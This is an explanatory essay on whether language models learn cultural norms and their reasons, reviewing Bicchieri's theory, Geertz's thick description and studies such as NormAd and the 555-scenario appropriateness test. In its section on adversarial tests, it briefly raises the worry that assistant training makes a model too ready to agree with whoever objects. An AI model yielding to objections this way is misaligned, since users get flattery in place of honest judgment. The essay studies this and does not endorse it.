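# Can AI systems learn implicit cultural norms and the reasons behind them?

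## What cultural norms are and what it means to know the reasons behind them

Cultural norms are the shared expectations by which people in a group judge one another's behaviour, such as how to greet a stranger, how late one may arrive for dinner and what to do with a present. People mostly pick them up by living among others who follow them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, encounter them in training. Developers train a model on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, then usually train it further to act as an assistant. The resulting model can often answer correctly when asked what counts as polite in a given country. Researchers disagree about how it does this. Some hold that text contains enough about human life for a model to learn norms and their reasons together. Others reply that a model can answer correctly from surface patterns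 in text without grasping why a norm matters to anyone. A third group argues that people, too, follow norms largely by completing patterns.

By one Chinese custom, a host who receives a wrapped gift thanks the guest, puts it aside and opens it only after the guest has left. Ellis and Ellis (2012) write in *While in China* that a Chinese friend waited until she got home to open a painting they had given her. Bryan Ellis was used to watching people's faces as they unwrap gifts, and he found it odd to wait for a text message to learn whether she liked it.

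### What makes the custom a norm

A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about how to behave in a situation, which members uphold through approval and disapproval. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Bicchieri (2014) explains norm-following in terms of two beliefs and a preference. People who follow a social norm believe that enough of the relevant group conforms (empirical expectations). They also believe that enough of the group thinks people ought to conform and may punish those who don't (normative expectations). They prefer to conform on the condition that they hold both beliefs.

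The host leaves the gift wrapped because she believes that other hosts do the same and that her guest would think less of her if she opened it. If she moved to a town where everyone unwraps presents at the door, she would probably start doing so too, without having changed her mind about greed or good manners. Bicchieri separates social norms from moral ones by this dependence on what other people do and expect. Someone can reasonably excuse not paying dues by saying that nobody else pays, but can't excuse an atrocity that way.

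She uses game theory to distinguish conventions as well. Suppose strangers can bow, shake hands or press their palms together. If everyone uses the same greeting, each person gets a payoff of 1. If one person greets differently, that person gets 0 and everyone else gets 1 − ε, where ε is too small to notice. Nobody has a motive to punish that person, so empirical expectations are enough to sustain the greeting.

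Cooperation is harder to sustain. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players, each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Both therefore defect and get their third-best outcome, although joint cooperation would have given both their second-best. Once a norm of cooperation exists and people disapprove of breaking it, defecting against a cooperator drops from the best outcome to the third-best, and joint cooperation becomes the best. Joint defection remains stable too, so the norm lasts only as long as people believe that others follow it.

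Other definitions start from how people react. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, count behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages its opposite. A sanction for a breach is any reaction that leaves the person who broke the norm worse off, from silence to exclusion. The two approaches give the same result for the unopened gift, but they differ on whether an observer should look for beliefs or reactions.

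### Implicit, explicit and arbitrary norms

An explicit norm is one that someone has stated in words, such as a house rule or a line in an etiquette guide. Cultural Atlas' *Chinese Culture*, part of an Australian educational resource, states that recipients do not open gifts immediately or in front of the giver. An implicit norm is one that members of a community follow and enforce without stating it. The gift custom can be implicit in a Chinese household where nobody has ever needed to say it, but explicit for a foreigner who reads it in a guidebook. Leibo and colleagues use "implicit" more narrowly, for norms that a community cannot put into any standard wording, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation.

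A guidebook leaves out part of what people know about a social norm. Bicchieri points out that social norms are far less specific than laws, which set out when and to whom they apply. People learn norms from typical cases, and end up knowing that they should accept and return gifts but not bribes, often without being able to say what distinguishes the two. She compares norms learned this way to default rules, which people apply without much thought until conforming becomes too burdensome.

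An arbitrary norm is one whose content could have been different without loss. The greetings are the standard example. (Bicchieri would call them conventions, not social norms, but collections of etiquette generally mix the two.) Leaving a gift unopened is only partly arbitrary. Modesty alone does not determine what people do with a present. Cultural Atlas' *Vietnamese Culture* describes a country that also prizes modesty, where givers show it by belittling the gift as too small, even after spending a lot on it. But where people read eagerness as greed, a host could not convey the same thing by opening the gift right away.

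### Three things people call the reason

The question "Why don't they open it?" has at least three kinds of answer, and people call each of them "the reason behind the norm."

One kind of reason is the purpose the norm serves. Skritter's *DON'T OPEN IT NOW!* (2025), a post from a language-learning company, explains the custom of not opening a gift in front of the giver as a way to save everyone's *mianzi*, or face, since nobody is there to see a disappointed look. Another is the value the norm expresses, which here is modesty. The city website Guangzhou International's *Gift Giving* says that unwrapping a gift in front of the giver, like accepting it hastily, makes a person look greedy, whereas a polite refusal or two shows humility. A third is the meaning the act has for the people in the room. According to Ellis and Ellis, a Chinese guest sees the host who modestly puts the present aside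 as the more cultured person.

The three can differ, and purpose is the easiest to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) warns against explaining a norm by its function alone, because the function is usually not why the norm arose, and many norms that persist are inefficient or unpopular. Bicchieri adds that people are often unaware of a norm's benefits, and that those who are aware of them frequently conform for less worthy motives. A statement of purpose may therefore be an outsider's theory, though members are much more reliable sources on what the norm means.

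Even members of a group can be wrong about what the others think of a norm. Bicchieri describes groups in which most people privately dislike a norm, see everyone else complying, and conclude that they are alone. One can imagine a circle of friends who for decades wait until guests leave to open their presents, although every host and guest would rather open them right away. Asked why they wait, they would all say "modesty". That answer correctly names the value attached to the practice, but the practice continues because each of them wrongly believes the others prefer it.

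Some norms have no reason beyond coordination or group membership. Strangers need a shared greeting, and in some places that greeting is a bow. In seventeenth-century England the Cavaliers, who sided with the king, wore their hair long, and the Puritan Roundheads wore it short. The encyclopedia quotes a Victorian writer for whom a man's locks were "a symbol of his creed". The haircut had a strong meaning, but the lengths could have been reversed, and anyone looking for a practical purpose in them would have had to make one up. Similarly, a language model asked why people in some place bow answers badly if it gives a deep rationale when the people themselves would say only that this is how one greets people.

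### Twitches, winks and unopened boxes

Anthropologists call an account of behaviour that includes its meaning a "thick description". Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, took the term and the following example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract the eyelids of their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch. The other is deliberately winking to a friend, to send a particular message in a code they both know without the rest of the company noticing. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends, and may have practised at home in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement every time. "Contracting his right eyelids" is the thin description of all of them. A thick description also identifies whether a boy is winking, mocking or rehearsing.

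The gift is ambiguous in the same way. "She put the box on the side table" could describe a courteous host, one uninterested in the present, one who means to snub the giver, or a foreign student trying out a custom from a textbook. Bryan Ellis saw the movement clearly but couldn't tell which of these it was.

Geertz disagreed with the anthropologist Ward Goodenough, who held that a culture consists of whatever one must know or believe "to operate in a manner acceptable to its members". On Goodenough's view, a set of rules that let an outsider pass for a native would fully describe the culture. Geertz thought this was confused. A person must know what counts as a wink in order to wink, but knowing how to wink is not the same as winking, and the ethnographer wants to understand the structure of meanings that makes a contracted eyelid a signal. A language model that always gave correct advice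 on Chinese gifts would meet Goodenough's standard, but it is much less clear whether it would meet Geertz's.

His own standard is hard to define precisely, however. Descombes (2002), in *A confusion of tongues*, notes that for Ryle a thick description is just a thin one plus adverbial information, whereas Geertz's anthropologist never has access to thin descriptions and works with conflicting interpretations from the start. Ryle's version is easier to test, because one can check whether a model adds the right "in order to" and "as a sign of" phrases.

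### How a language model comes by its knowledge

Most of the information a model can use comes from its first, large round of training on text. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that must throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. In 2016 AI safety researchers saw this as a hard problem, because they expected to have to specify such common sense by hand. A language model has already learned from text that a phone probably belongs to somebody.

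Text can show people following a norm, or it can state the norm. A character in a novel or a person in a chat log may simply put a present aside unopened, while a travel guide may state that Chinese people do this. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) argues that projects which mine online discussion for statements about cultures mainly collect stereotypes. For example, a person from the American Midwest who asks for a "pop" is using the local word for a fizzy drink, whereas the remark that Midwesterners say "pop" is part of what people believe about them. Training text contains both kinds of evidence, and readers can't tell from a model's fluent answer about a culture which kind it is based on. A child in a Chinese family also learns from the sharp look she gets when she reaches for the wrapping paper, but a model can ordinarily learn from such looks only if someone has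 written about them.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can add knowledge of norms, and it also shapes tone and habits, including which culture's norms the model follows when nobody specifies a culture (its default culture).

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models judge etiquette when the prompt gives them different amounts of cultural information. It contains about 2,600 short scenes of etiquette from 75 countries, with no place names, and asks whether what a character did was acceptable. In one version, the model also gets the country and must recall the norm from training. In another, it gets the country and an abstract value, such as "hygiene in dining" for India, and must work out that one should not eat with the left hand. In the easiest version, it gets the rule itself and only has to apply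 it. Even then, the best models of 2024 scored below 82 per cent, compared with more than 95 per cent for people. Those models are now old, but the design is still useful because it separates what a model remembers from how well it uses information in the prompt.

### Five things one can test

The question "Does the model understand the norm?" is too vague to test. In the example of the unopened gift, it covers five narrower tasks, and a model may succeed at some and fail at others.

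The simplest task is to predict the verdict, the judgment that an act is acceptable or unacceptable, without the reason for it. For example, a model might judge whether it is acceptable for a host in Guangzhou to unwrap a present in front of the guest. Researchers usually pose this as a forced choice, in which the model picks among given options. A model can answer correctly from a single sentence in an etiquette guide.

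Knowing a norm also requires knowing where it holds. This is a judgment of applicability, whether the norm bears on the case at all, and it is separate from conformity, whether the act follows the norm. Cultural Atlas' *Taiwanese Culture* reports much the same custom in Taiwan. At many Christmas gatherings, however, people are expected to open presents in front of the giver. In a study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Pick Gifts That Will "Wow" Rather Than Satisfy Recipients*, givers most enjoyed the presents that drew the biggest reactions, especially if they could watch the unwrapping. Knowing the country doesn't settle every case either, because customs change. Guangzhou International describes gift customs that are already shifting through contact with foreigners.

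An exception to a norm is a case that its wording covers but in which members of the culture accept that people need not follow it. Skritter gives a Chinese phrase that a giver can use to tell the recipient it is fine to open the present now. In Japan, according to Japan Harvest's *Gift-giving in Japan*, the recipient may ask first, though the giver will often say no. A model could have memorised both, so cases that no guide lists are a better test of whether it knows the reason for the norm. Suppose the box holds an ice-cream cake. If the reason for waiting is to avoid looking greedy, someone who knows that can work out that a host does nothing wrong by opening the box to put the cake in the freezer.

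Different reasons for a norm also imply different exceptions to it. According to Business Wales' *Japan*, Japanese people open gifts in private so that nobody can compare them with other people's. If that were the only reason, the custom would serve no purpose when there is only one guest and one gift, but someone who wanted to avoid looking greedy would still have a reason to wait.

One can also ask the model for an open-ended explanation. But Ellis and Ellis, Skritter and the city of Guangzhou have all published explanations, so the model may give a good answer from memory. "It shows respect" is a weak answer because it would fit nearly any custom in any country. A better answer would include how the host would appear, and to whom, if she opened the box.

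The last task is to act on the norm unasked. A chatbot receives no presents, so it can act on this norm only through its advice. A user might ask for a few charming words to say when his host in Chengdu unwraps his gift. A model that would pass a quiz on Chinese gifts may still write the speech without mentioning that the host will probably not unwrap anything while he is there. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) tests for lapses of this kind with 40 generated prompts for each norm. Half of the prompts don't name the country, and some call for awareness of a norm that the prompt never states. A model can also bring up a norm where it isn't relevant. Zhou and colleagues distinguish knowing how to respond differently to different cultures from knowing when to do so. A user with a Chinese surname who is planning a child's birthday party in Toronto may have no use for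 advice about leaving the presents wrapped.

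## The case that text is enough to learn norms

People usually write about a norm when somebody has broken it, when they disagree about it, or when they have to teach it to a child or a newcomer, and they often say why it matters. For example, a guest might complain on a forum that her host tore the paper off her present in front of everyone. Some replies agree that it looked greedy, and others explain that he probably grew up somewhere else. Those who think text is enough argue that a model trained on millions of such exchanges can learn both the norms and the reasons behind them.

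The argument relies on how training works. A model gets the beginning of a passage and assigns probabilities to what could come next, and training then adjusts it to give more probability to the words that actually followed. Suppose a story reads: "He opened the present while she was still taking off her coat. On the way home she told her husband that". The next words may well be about the host's manners if the story is set in Chengdu, but are more likely to be about how pleased he looked if it is set in Chicago. To predict both continuations well, a model needs something that works like knowledge of the norm, and if the next word is "because", it also needs the reason. Memorising sentences helps little, since most passages are new.

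*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) connects the idea that text is enough to learn norms with theories from the 1950s onwards that meaning can emerge from how words occur together. It also cites research showing that infants pick up regularities without explicit instruction.

Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) provided early support in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, which compared chatbots with people on a test of social judgment. Some of the chatbots did better than people on average, although nobody had trained them specifically for social settings. In PsyPost's *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations study finds*, Mittelstädt concludes that social conventions are "encoded as readable patterns" in the training text. Those models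 are now old, and not all were reliable. Google's Gemini sometimes rated the same action best in one run and worst in another.

### Why embodied cognition predicts otherwise

Theories of embodied cognition hold that people's understanding grows out of perceiving, moving and acting with a body. On this view, a child learns norms through experiences like the sharp look she gets when she reaches for the wrapping paper. Strimling and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which social understanding requires direct experience of social situations, from a moderate one, in which people can also acquire it from language that describes other people's experiences. On the moderate version, someone who has never attended a funeral can learn from novels how to behave at one. Only the strong version conflicts with the argument from text.

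*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) defends the embodied view. It argues that people build a shared picture of the world, including moral and social norms, by interacting and learning together, whereas developers still train AI systems mostly on text that the systems take in passively. It suggests that systems trained in continuous interaction with people could understand human values better. This is a plausible account of how people usually learn norms, but it doesn't show that lived experience is necessary, which is the point in dispute.

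Researchers can test the strong version, which predicts that a system that has never sat on a bus or in a church will be poor at judging what people may do there, especially where the rules are unwritten.

### Rating 555 everyday scenarios

To test this, Strimling and colleagues created 555 scenarios by combining 37 everyday behaviours, such as arguing, belching, kissing and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church, a job interview and one's own room. Few etiquette guides are likely to cover combinations such as doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator, so a model could not get far by recalling stated rules. In January 2023, 555 Americans (the matching number is a coincidence) each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

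The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating that people in the United States would give. They told it to reply with only a number, allowed two decimals, and averaged five answers for each scenario. The estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the average human ratings (R² = 0.89).

A high R² is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the contrasts are easy. Anyone can tell that fighting in church is worse than laughing in a bar. The researchers therefore also compared the model with each participant, as follows:

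1. For each scenario that a participant rated, take the distance between her rating and the group's average.
2. Average these distances to get her mean absolute error. If she answers 6 where the average is 7.5, and 2 where it is 1.5, her errors are 1.5 and 0.5, and the mean is 1.
3. Calculate the model's mean absolute error in the same way.
4. Count the share of participants whose error is larger than the model's. That share is the model's percentile.

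GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, less than any of the 555 participants. People could answer only in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, and the model was still more accurate than 553 participants. Because participants had rated different scenarios, the researchers repeated the comparison for each person using only the 50 scenarios that person had seen, and the results were almost identical.

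OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 in the summer of 2025. In August the researchers ran the same test on three other models:

| Model | Participants beaten (decimals) | Participants beaten (whole numbers) | Mean error (decimals) | Mean error (whole numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
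| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

GPT-5 had the highest R², 0.91, but a larger mean error than GPT-4.5. This can happen because R² doesn't change when all the estimates are shifted by the same amount or scaled by the same factor. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest R², 0.82, perhaps partly because its answers clustered at a few values such as 4.25 and 7.85.

The four models' results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of embodied cognition. They are compatible with the moderate version, since the people who wrote the training text had bodies and described their experiences. Strimling and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they attribute the models' performance to "linguistic data alone". All four are commercial assistants that can also process images, and their developers trained them further on people's judgments of their answers, which are a little like the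 approval and disapproval people learn from.

### The models' mistakes

GPT-4.5's largest error was on waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 3.02, while people's average rating was 7.72. The other three models overestimated by only 0.13 to 1.13 points, and they have no experience of friends or rooms either, so a lack of experience probably doesn't explain the error. GPT-4.5 may have misread an odd phrase.

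Errors that all four models made are better evidence of a limit:

- **Mumbling at the movies.** People gave it 4.00, and the models between 1.04 and 1.92. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models applied the word's generally bad connotations, although in a cinema a low voice is the most considerate way to say something.
- **Kissing at the movies.** People gave it 4.57, and the models between 6.11 and 7.53. The researchers' guess is that books and films contain many kisses in cinemas and seldom mention the annoyance of the people sitting nearby.
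- **Drinking water at a job interview.** People gave it 5.39, and the models overestimated it by between 1.46 and 2.89 points.

The models differed widely in their ratings of reading in church. People rated it 6.43, probably because they thought of hymn books and scripture. GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 rated it about four points lower, as people might if the book were a novel, while GPT-5 rated it 1.62 points higher than people did.

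Across all 555 scenarios, any two models' errors had a correlation between 0.29 and 0.60. The researchers think that some social understanding may require more than patterns in text, though they call this interpretation speculative. The correlation could also come from shared training data. AI companies train on much of the same text, so if that text misrepresents cinemas, all their models will be wrong in the same direction. A small part of the correlation comes from the calculation. Each error is a model's estimate minus the same human average, so any chance error in that average shifts every model's error by the same amount.

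Models also seem able to close some of the gaps without having a body. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro underestimated the rating for reading in class by about five points, but GPT-5 was off by only 0.19.

### Predicting the average and giving one's own view

The main objection to the study is that people and models did different tasks. The models predicted the average rating, while people rated how appropriate they themselves found the behaviour. Suppose half the participants rate praying aloud on a bus at 3 and the other half at 7. The average is 5, so a model that answers 5 has no error, and every participant is counted as off by two points even though none of them was wrong about their own opinion.

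Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they are reporting what they think the shared norm is more than their own preference. On this account, people and models are estimating the same thing. The researchers cite work on pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge what the others think, as evidence that people try to infer others' attitudes when they make social judgments.

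The reply is convincing for belching at a job interview, where hardly anyone's private view differs from the norm, but less so where people disagree. Pluralistic ignorance also counts against the reply, since it occurs only when people's own attitudes differ from what they believe others think. Friends who would all rather open presents at once, but think the others want to wait, could rate doing so either way. Even if each rating is an honest estimate of the norm, only the models were told to aim for the average. The researchers accept this difference as a limitation and suggest giving people and models the same task.

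The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, argues the opposite, that the test favours people because their own ratings define the right answers. Both points are correct, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) gave 2,046 people and 35 models the same tasks. Respondents read statements such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up" and said whether they agreed and whether most other people would. The consensus score is the share of statements on which a respondent's own answer matches the human majority, and the awareness score is the share on which the respondent predicts that majority correctly. The overall score is their geometric mean, √(consensus × awareness). Because the answers are yes or no, respondents can't do well by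 choosing the middle of a scale.

On this test, 25 of the 35 models scored below the median person. The best, Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5 per cent of people. The models gave different answers for their "own" view and the majority's on only about 10 per cent of statements. Most of the models were older than those in the study of everyday norms, and the statements were about common sense in general, many of them facts or aphorisms. The gap between 64.5 per cent and nearly 100 may therefore have several causes, but it is still a reason not to treat the percentiles in the table as a measure of how much better the models know the norms than people do.

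### Norms that people seldom write down

Another challenge is that some norms are so obvious that people may hardly ever mention them. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes everyday norms about physical objects, such as not using a stranger's toothbrush, hard to learn from text.

In one test, someone asks an assistant for "the mug" when there are several. Under the norm, a person serving drinks means a clean mug, and a person washing up means a dirty one. The researchers generated 9,000 such scenes from 51 they had first tested on people. GPT-4.1, the best of the 12 models tested, most of them small, chose the intended object in 57 per cent of scenes from the description alone, and in 60 per cent when also given the scene in formal notation. When the researchers added a list of the norms, it reached 99.6 per cent.

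The researchers conclude that models lack a strong knowledge of such norms but can follow them when told. That is one possible reading, but it would be surprising if GPT-4.1 had not learned that people prefer to drink from clean mugs. The list of norms also indicated which consideration the researchers had in mind, in scenes they had deliberately made ambiguous. Human participants chose only the intended object in just 31 to 65 per cent of answers, depending on the norm, though many others chose it together with another object. Defenders of the argument from text can add that people do write about obvious norms when somebody breaks them, for example when a man finds his flatmate using his toothbrush.

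The words "this" and "that" test knowledge more closely tied to the body, since their use depends on where the speaker is. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) describes two people at opposite ends of a table with three plates of fruit, one near each person and one in the middle. One person says to eat "this" or "that" plate. The researchers asked 320 native speakers, half of English and half of Chinese, what would be left in scenarios like this. When English speakers were the ones saying "that", they mostly took it to mean the plate far from them. Chinese speakers split almost evenly, but they were better at adopting the other person's viewpoint.

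The five models, all from 2025, showed no such difference between the languages. They also often answered that all the plates remained, an answer people almost never gave. GPT-5.1 gave it in 18 to 46 per cent of cases, depending on the condition. Wang and colleagues infer that models do not understand the contrast between near and far.

The lack of a difference between English and Chinese matters more for norms, because it concerns a habit that speakers follow without stating it. The other inference is weaker, because a model that answers "all of them" after somebody has just emptied a plate may have lost track of the story. That answer is wrong wherever the plate was. When the speaker said "this" about a plate near herself, GPT-5.1 gave the same answer as most people in 72 per cent of English cases and 80 per cent of Chinese ones, close to the human figures of 76.5 and 84.5 per cent. The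 test had only 80 questions per language, and it described in words a situation that people normally see.

### Verdicts without reasons

The 555 scenarios thus remain the strongest evidence that text is enough, but they cover only one country, and people have written a great deal about it in English. The same group also compared models with individual respondents in 90 societies and found that the models beat, on average, between 46 and 82 per cent of a society's respondents (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*).

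The ratings also don't measure what a model will do. Häggström stresses that a system can know a norm without being inclined to follow it, as is often true of people.

Above all, the scenarios test only half of the argument. Its defenders hold that a model learns norms and their reasons together, but the researchers asked for a number and told the models not to justify it. A model could place belching in church near the bottom of the scale without having learned why churchgoers would mind. A model that predicts verdicts well may also get the reasons wrong. When thousands of writers judge an act a little too harshly or too leniently, their errors tend to cancel out, so a model that has learned from all of them can be closer to the average than any one of them. Explanations don't average out this way. If most writers repeat the same outsider's theory about why Chinese hosts leave presents wrapped,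 a model that predicts text well will repeat it too.

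## The case that correct answers do not show understanding

Sceptics make two arguments against treating correct answers as a sign of understanding. They often conflate the two, though one can accept either and reject the other. The argument from evidence is that correct answers don't show how a model arrived at them. Even when a model gives the right reason for a norm, it may be repeating an explanation from its training text. The argument from participation is that people understand a norm by taking part in the way of life it belongs to, so a system that only reads about that life can't understand the norm, however good its answers are.

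### Moral performance and moral competence

Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities set out the argument from evidence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They identify a "facsimile problem", which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Knowing how developers build the models doesn't help because, as *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains, nothing in their architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to reflect.

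Haas and colleagues therefore distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's knowledge of her language from her use of it. In people, good performance is usually decent evidence of competence. A child who correctly multiplies 17 by 24 probably knows how to multiply, since few children memorise that product. But a model's training data may contain the question and its answer many times. "You can perform well but not understand," the philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the roadmap, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's magazine.

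*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a slightly different version of this worry, that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Unfamiliar cases can expose a missing reasoning process, but testing for stable commitments requires comparing the model's answers across many cases.

The roadmap is about morality, but the problem arises for social norms too. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* treats both as matters of "normative competence", the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield uses the same term for working out which norms a group enforces. May and his co-authors accept that morality varies between cultures, and suggest that the world may need a joint effort to develop culturally specific tests.

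### Tests that an imitator should fail

Haas and colleagues want adversarial tests, meaning questions designed to expose a system that only imitates. According to UAB Reporter, today's models have in effect memorised the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them. Psychologists also designed those questions to reveal human biases, but models have different weaknesses. New tests should use cases that no model has seen and in which guessing the expected answer leads to a wrong one.

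One of the roadmap's examples involves artificial insemination within a family. *Moral evaluations*, a set of lecture slides by Moore and Gottlieb, presents a similar case in two versions. In both, a married couple want a child, and the infertile husband's father agrees to help. In the first version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the second, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with everyone's consent and full disclosure. Either way, the husband would be half-brother to the child he raises. A system that relied on what people usually write about sex and close relatives might condemn both versions, whereas one that responded to deceit and consent would treat them very differently.

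Testers can vary cases in this way systematically. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine to keep a surprise party secret, so a competent model should change its verdict when the party is added. It should not change its verdict when the lie moves from a Monday to a Tuesday. It should also give the same verdict when only the wording or format of the question changes, which older models often failed to do. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers shifted when they relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

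*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* applies the same idea to explanations. It challenges each step of a model's argument, on the assumption that an imitation will break down where a real argument would hold. This assumption is doubtful because online discussions are full of challenges and replies, which a model could also have learned to imitate. Even a model with a real argument could fail if its training as an assistant has made it too ready to agree with whoever is objecting.

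### Why matching verdicts on prepared cases is a weak test

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one examined the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard, such as the judgments of paid online workers. Only 33 asked the models to justify their verdicts, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether the verdicts were actually based on the justifications given.

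Their main complaint is that whoever writes a test case has already decided which facts matter, which they say amounts to doing "99% of the work" for the model. According to *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), writers cut details that have no moral bearing, choose words such as "steal" and "lie" that signal what is at stake, and finish with a question that calls for a judgment. The 555 everyday scenarios in the study by Strimling and colleagues are an extreme case, since each consists only of a behaviour and a place. In ordinary life, a person also has to notice that a norm is involved.

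Kilov and colleagues compare predicting verdicts with predicting how people answer arithmetic problems. A system that predicted those answers perfectly would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, but that wouldn't mean it knew any mathematics. The comparison works less well for social norms. Everyone can be wrong about division, but a social norm consists of a group's shared expectations, so someone who predicts them accurately does know something about the norm itself. The comparison is stronger for the reasons behind norms, because a popular explanation of a custom can be false.

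### Noisy cases and newer models

Kilov and colleagues also tested how much the preparation of cases matters. They had six models and a group of lay people analyse 12 published moral cases, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs without being told which came from a model. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five skills tested, and four of the six did better at identifying the morally relevant features.

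The researchers then tested the models on 12 unpublished cases, after removing morally loaded words and adding irrelevant details. This time three of the six models did worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features. Each model was given a score β relative to the lay answers, and the estimated chance that an assessor would prefer the model's answer is e^β / (1 + e^β). GPT-4o scored 0.33 on the published cases, which is a 58 per cent chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 on the new cases, or 41 per cent.

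The drop fits the facsimile problem, but the new cases differed from the old ones in being both unpublished and cluttered, so the experiment can't show whether the models had relied on memory or got distracted. The assessors also rated professional philosophers no higher than lay people, so their preferences may be a crude measure. And the researchers had picked the best human answer to each case.

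The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,000 cases. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, then did so again after the researchers added an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. A separate program converted the lists to vectors and scored their similarity in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Lists for the original and altered versions of a case had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what those features were about.

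This is good evidence that noise no longer throws the best models off. It is weaker evidence against imitation because, as the researchers point out, a model that gave the same stock answer to everything would look perfectly stable. GPT-5.4 also wrote the cases, so they may be tidier than real life even with the noise.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, challenge another pessimistic result. For an earlier benchmark, MoReBench, philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis of each of several hundred dilemmas should cover. The models' free-form analyses met only about 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria, but the philosophers had not written free-form analyses themselves. When Zhu and Lazar gave three leading models the philosophers' task of writing a checklist, the models' checklists covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers' contained.

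However, the same experiment gives sceptics some support. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model from 2024, covered 81 per cent of the considerations, although its free-form analyses scored only 54. If a model this weak can list most of them, listing them probably doesn't take much reasoning. The points that only the models included were also often generic. In the category of practical wisdom or framing, which includes advice such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way, the researchers counted 2,559 points found only in the models' checklists and 542 found only in the philosophers'. The numbers were nearly equal for consequences, harms and benefits. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether models make their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

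Lazar now writes that picking out what matters morally in written cases "basically seems solved" on his group's test, though he adds that the test may be too easy. His view has changed considerably since the survey, and the newer results support him on the ability to spot relevant features.

### Experiments that could settle the argument from evidence

A better experiment would use norms that no model could have read about. Suppose a researcher invents a village where people leave any gift of food outside overnight before eating it. Half the models learn that this lets the ancestors taste the food first. The other half learn that it lets the family check whether animals will touch the food, because a neighbour once poisoned somebody. The researcher then asks whether the family should leave out a sealed tin of biscuits from a trusted aunt. There is little reason to test the biscuits for poison,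 but the reason about the ancestors may still apply. Models that used the reason would answer differently in the two conditions, while models that had only learned to repeat the rule would not. Changing irrelevant details, such as the colour of the tin, would show whether the models also respond to changes that shouldn't matter.

Checking whether a model sticks to the reasons it gives would also help. Snoswell and colleagues argue that a justification is valuable only if the agent would treat the same consideration as binding in other, similar cases. If a model says that opening a present looks greedy, it should also object to other behaviour that looks greedy in that setting, and should not object to opening a present where doing so couldn't look greedy. Testers could ask for the reason in one conversation and present the other cases in separate ones, so that the model can't rely on what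 it has just written to stay consistent.

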